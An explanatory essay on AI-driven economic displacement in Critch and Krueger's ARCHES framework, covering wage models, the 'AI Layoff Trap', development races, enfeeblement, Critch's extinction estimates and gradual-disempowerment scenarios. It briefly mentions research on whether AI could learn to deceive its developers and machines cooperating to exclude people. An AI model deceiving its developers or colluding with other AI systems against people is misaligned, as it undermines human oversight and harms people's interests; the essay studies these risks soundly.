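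If machines outbid people for land and energy, people could die even without the pollution that ARCHES describes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a short version of this route, in which AI takes over paid work and people can no longer afford to survive. It suggests that much of the response would have to come late in the process, by ensuring that people's needs are met. That is a job for governments, so it depends on their accountability, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken.

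Critch's view has become much more pessimistic than the one in ARCHES. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50% chance, on top of other AI risks, that humanity will gradually hand over control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. The figure is his personal judgement, and he placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Much as in ARCHES, he expects this to happen through the automation of industries that can together sustain an economy without humans.

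*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in two scenarios of gradual disempowerment, one of them by Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is questionable because chip factories and power grids need stable societies and paying customers. If wages collapsed and most consumers stopped spending, investment in AI might collapse too, before machines could manage on their own.

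### Wages as automation nears completion

Wages determine how soon most people would have to rely on dividends or the state. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, explain how wages can rise while workers receive a smaller share of output. They prove that, under competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output), the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per worker. If labour's share is above that level, more automation raises wages. They estimate that labour's share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, and that its fall accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

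The textbook Cobb–Douglas production function shows how this can happen. If k is capital per worker and s is labour's share, output per worker is k^(1−s) and the wage is s × k^(1−s). With k set at 10, an invented figure, the results are:

| Labour's share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 43% | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| 0% | 10.0 | 0 |

As the share shrinks, the wage peaks at a share of about 43% and then falls to zero, although output keeps rising. More capital can make up for a smaller share. If k is 1,000, a 5% share gives a wage of about 35, more than twenty times the wage in the top row. Workers could therefore become much richer while their share of the economy became very small, as in relative disempowerment.

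The outcome also depends on how easily employers can substitute AI for labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), labour's share falls whenever this elasticity is above one, but wages still rise if AI complements workers sufficiently. Under the model's baseline settings, labour's share falls and wages rise. If AI is a perfect substitute for labour, wages fall. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* also finds that automation could raise or lower wages.

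*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) responds to a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo with a more hopeful result for workers. Moravec's paradox is that many physical tasks that are easy for people, such as walking across a cluttered room, are hard for machines. The paper proves that if machines can never do one essential physical task, labour keeps a fixed share of income however much computing power there is. The proof uses a Cobb–Douglas function that combines cognitive and physical work. If physical work has an exponent of 0.2, workers keep 20% of income. With a function in which cognitive work could easily replace physical work, labour's share could still fall towards zero as computing power grew.

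In the Cobb–Douglas case, workers who did the essential task would also have enormous trade leverage, because output would stop without them. But Critch and Krueger are concerned with an economy that can sustain and expand itself without people. The theorem assumes such an economy is impossible, so it is reassuring only if machines will never learn to do some essential task.

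## How displacement relates to development races and human enfeeblement

Competing developers build the AI that displaces workers, and people who stop doing a task may lose the ability to do it. ARCHES treats this competition and loss of ability as two other Tier 2 conditions, unsafe development races (Type 2a) and human enfeeblement (Type 2c). The table compares all three conditions as Critch and Krueger describe them.

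| Condition | Who is involved | Tier 1 risks it raises | Suggested prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe development races (2a) | Competing AI developers | 1a to 1e | Weaker incentives to take risks that society would not accept |
| Economic displacement (2b) | Most people | 1a | Coordination mechanisms that keep humans and human-aligned AI economically relevant |
| Human enfeeblement (2c) | People who rely on AI, and their institutions | 1a to 1d | Agreed measures of mental and physical health, so that people notice a decline |

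Displacement has the shortest list of risk types because Types 1b to 1e all require a single development team, and an automated economy doesn't have one. But Critch and Krueger also expect displacement to cause enfeeblement, which would make individual teams more likely to make mistakes and have accidents. Displacement could therefore indirectly increase the risk of Types 1b, 1c and 1d.

The ARCHES list of risks that enfeeblement could worsen should probably also include Type 1e. That type includes cases where a confused moral argument persuades developers to release a dangerous system, and people who reason less well would presumably be easier to persuade.

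### Races to build AI and races to adopt it

In a development race, two teams compete to build powerful AI for the wealth or power that the better system would bring. Even if both know how hard it is to make such a system safe, they may move resources away from safety to get ahead. This makes them more likely to overlook prepotence or misalignment, or to create a dangerous combination of technologies that neither team planned. Rushing also makes it harder to set up security against theft and accidents. A military or terrorist group that was losing might deliberately deploy its system to overthrow its rivals by force.

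The companies whose competition displaces workers mostly buy AI rather than develop it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch treats competition among these companies and competition among AI developers as similar processes. A developer that keeps its safety standards falls behind, and so does a company that keeps its managers. He adds that competition has sometimes raised standards, and that its effects are likely to differ between industries. This qualification applies more to safety standards than to jobs. Customers who fear unsafe AI may pay extra for a careful developer's product, but few will pay extra to a company for keeping staff it doesn't need.

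ARCHES does not connect development races and displacement in its accounts of the two conditions. The two seem likely to be connected, because much of the wealth that developers are racing for would come from companies that want to automate work, and a race would bring capable systems to market sooner. But displacement can also happen without a race. In the fastest version of Critch's Production Web scenario, it begins when one company gives away its bargaining software.

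*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the competition to adopt AI. A company saves money when it replaces a worker, but the worker then has less to spend, which reduces sales for every company in the sector. In one illustration, AI does a job for 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income. Replacing one worker then saves the company 70% of a wage and costs the sector 35% of a wage in sales. With ten equal companies, the one that automates bears only a tenth of the lost sales, or 3.5% of a wage.

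Automation also becomes harder as a company does more of it. If s is the saving per job, ℓ the lost sales, N the number of companies and k the rate at which integration costs rise, each company automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs. Their joint profits would be highest at a share of only (s − ℓ)/k. If k is one wage, which is an invented value, ten companies would each automate 66.5% of their jobs, although they would all make more money at 35%. Two companies would each automate 52.5%, and a monopolist would automate 35%.

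Each company's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement to limit automation would not last. A universal basic income would support displaced workers, but neither it nor a tax on capital income would change the companies' incentives. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated job would work if it equalled the loss the company imposes on the others. In the example, a tax of 31.5% of a wage would reduce automation to 35%.

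They point to the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. An employer's explanation of its own layoffs is weak evidence of their cause, and the employment records discussed earlier show much smaller effects across whole economies.

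The model also describes an earlier stage than Type 2b. Companies in the model share an interest in limiting automation only because they need workers as customers, whereas in Type 2b machines do most of the buying. If machine customers replaced all the lost sales, ℓ would be zero, and 70% automation would be best for companies both individually and collectively. They would then have no self-interested reason to support the tax.

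### Sharing control of AI development

Critch and Krueger's main technical proposal for ending development races is Objective 7.2, "avoiding races by sharing control". If companies and governments could easily oversee one AI system together, fewer teams would feel they had to build their own first. The system might take account of several users' beliefs and values, or it might not run until several people had entered their passwords. Two teams that disagreed about who would win a race could ask a trusted third party to help settle the question, then combine their efforts and give the likely winner slightly more influence. Critch and Krueger warn that this may be difficult within the letter and spirit of antitrust law.

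Even if the plan worked perfectly, it might not reduce displacement. Suppose two rival developers merged their projects and sold a safe system under joint control. The ten companies in the example above would still compete with one another, so each would still have a reason to automate 66.5% of its jobs. Companies that had been waiting for a safer product might automate sooner.

The joint developers could slow displacement by abusing their market power. If they raised the cost of AI from 30% to 50% of a wage, each company would automate 46.5% of its jobs. Governments that shared control could also limit what customers used the system for, but that would be a separate decision from ending the race.

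Critch also gives separate probabilities for early and gradual extinction. In the comments on his 2024 post, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he puts a 35% chance on humanity losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and dying out as a result. He puts a further 50% on extinction through a gradual handover to AI in futures that avoid this early disaster. If people got through the early danger, the chance of extinction from the gradual process would be 50 out of 65, or about 77%. Early loss of control need not involve a race, but on these figures ending every race would not be enough to prevent extinction.

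One commenter doubted that the two dangers were so separate. The commenter argued that technology advanced enough to run an economy without people could probably kill everyone much faster, by accident or on purpose, even if developers had solved the problem of controlling AI. Critch agreed about extinctions completed within a decade, but his estimate for the gradual process includes deaths as late as 2050.

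### From replaced work to weaker people

Critch and Krueger suggest that people could become physically and mentally weaker if machines replaced most or all human labour. Individuals and institutions would then make worse decisions and might mismanage hazardous technologies inherited from earlier generations. The result could be a disaster, whether or not it involved AI. Their discussion of human-compatible equilibria also describes displacement as leading to enfeeblement.

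People could also become weaker without losing their jobs. Critch and Krueger warn that consumers who hand too many tasks to AI systems may lose the ability to do them. Alice, the business owner who outsourced her blog, would get out of practice at writing while still running her company. Conversely, someone who loses a desk job may read and exercise more. Whether people become weaker therefore depends largely on how they use the time that machines save them.

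There is some evidence that working with AI can weaken a skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall.

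AI can also prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. Participants who used the assistant mainly to ask for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it write the code.

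These studies support the idea that AI assistance can weaken particular skills, but the doctors and developers were still doing their jobs, so neither study tests whether people decline after machines replace them. A doctor missing more adenomas is also a much narrower loss of ability than a society being unable to manage its power stations. The studies do suggest that displacement could lead to enfeeblement by depriving people of practice. If employers hire fewer young people for work that AI can do, as some of the employment records indicate, fewer people will get the practice they need to become experts.

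Enfeeblement might also lead to displacement, in which case each condition could make the other worse. Critch and Krueger do not say this in their accounts of either condition, but it follows from their explanation of why people lose roles, since someone out of practice may work more slowly and make worse decisions. In the earlier example, an employer needed a reward of 4 to keep a person whose work was worth 10. If loss of practice reduced that value to 8, the employer would need a reward of 6.

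### Where the remedies help and where they conflict

Critch and Krueger think Direction 9, research on how AI systems can shut down safely or hand over control, might help reduce both displacement and enfeeblement. Such research is needed because a self-driving car, for example, cannot simply stop steering. If many people took part in training and drills for these handovers, they would have paid work that kept their minds active. The Polish study illustrates why the practice could matter, since a doctor who takes over when the software fails needs the skill that may have faded. People who provide an essential backup would also have some leverage in trade.

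A drill produces nothing a company can sell, however, so competition would encourage companies to cut drills unless a regulator required them. The machine might also act too fast for anyone to take over in time. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that people and machines operate on different time scales. They add that a method for handing control of a car to one driver might fail for air traffic control, where several people would have to coordinate the takeover.

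Direction 17 would put people into a hierarchy of AI systems in which lower systems ask higher ones for guidance. Humans could answer questions at every level or only at the top. If there were three levels and each system supervised ten others, involving humans at every level would create 111 roles for people instead of one. Critch and Krueger say this would reduce displacement, and also enfeeblement if the roles exercised valuable skills. They add that institutions might include too few people, to work faster or avoid accountability.

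Research on cooperation between machines could make both conditions worse. Direction 12 studies how decision-makers behave when they can inspect each other's workings, partly to find out whether an AI system could learn to deceive its developers. Direction 19 asks whether AI systems could learn to treat people well from a basic principle such as loyalty or reciprocity. Either could help machines cooperate with one another and exclude people from productive work. Critch and Krueger recommend thinking from the start about how humans would fit in. For a related direction on coordination, they suggest that methods that let a human take the place of one of the machines may be much safer in the long run.

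Critch and Krueger warn that better ways for one person to delegate to one AI system could make developers in a race more willing to deploy their systems and make consumers more dependent on AI. They do not mention displacement in that warning, but an assistant that reliably does what its user wants would also be a better substitute for an employee.

Tools that help end development races could also enfeeble people. To share control, rival developers may need help agreeing on a plan when they disagree about the facts. Critch and Krueger point out that if AI could always find such a plan, people would have less reason to settle their factual disagreements, and their beliefs could gradually become less accurate.

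Critch has more recently proposed protecting the economic and political power of industries that care for people, especially healthcare. People would keep some influence as customers, and good healthcare could limit physical and mental decline. A commenter asked how these industries could stay powerful if people had no economic, political or military power to support them. Critch replied that he had no model for that situation, because people must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction.
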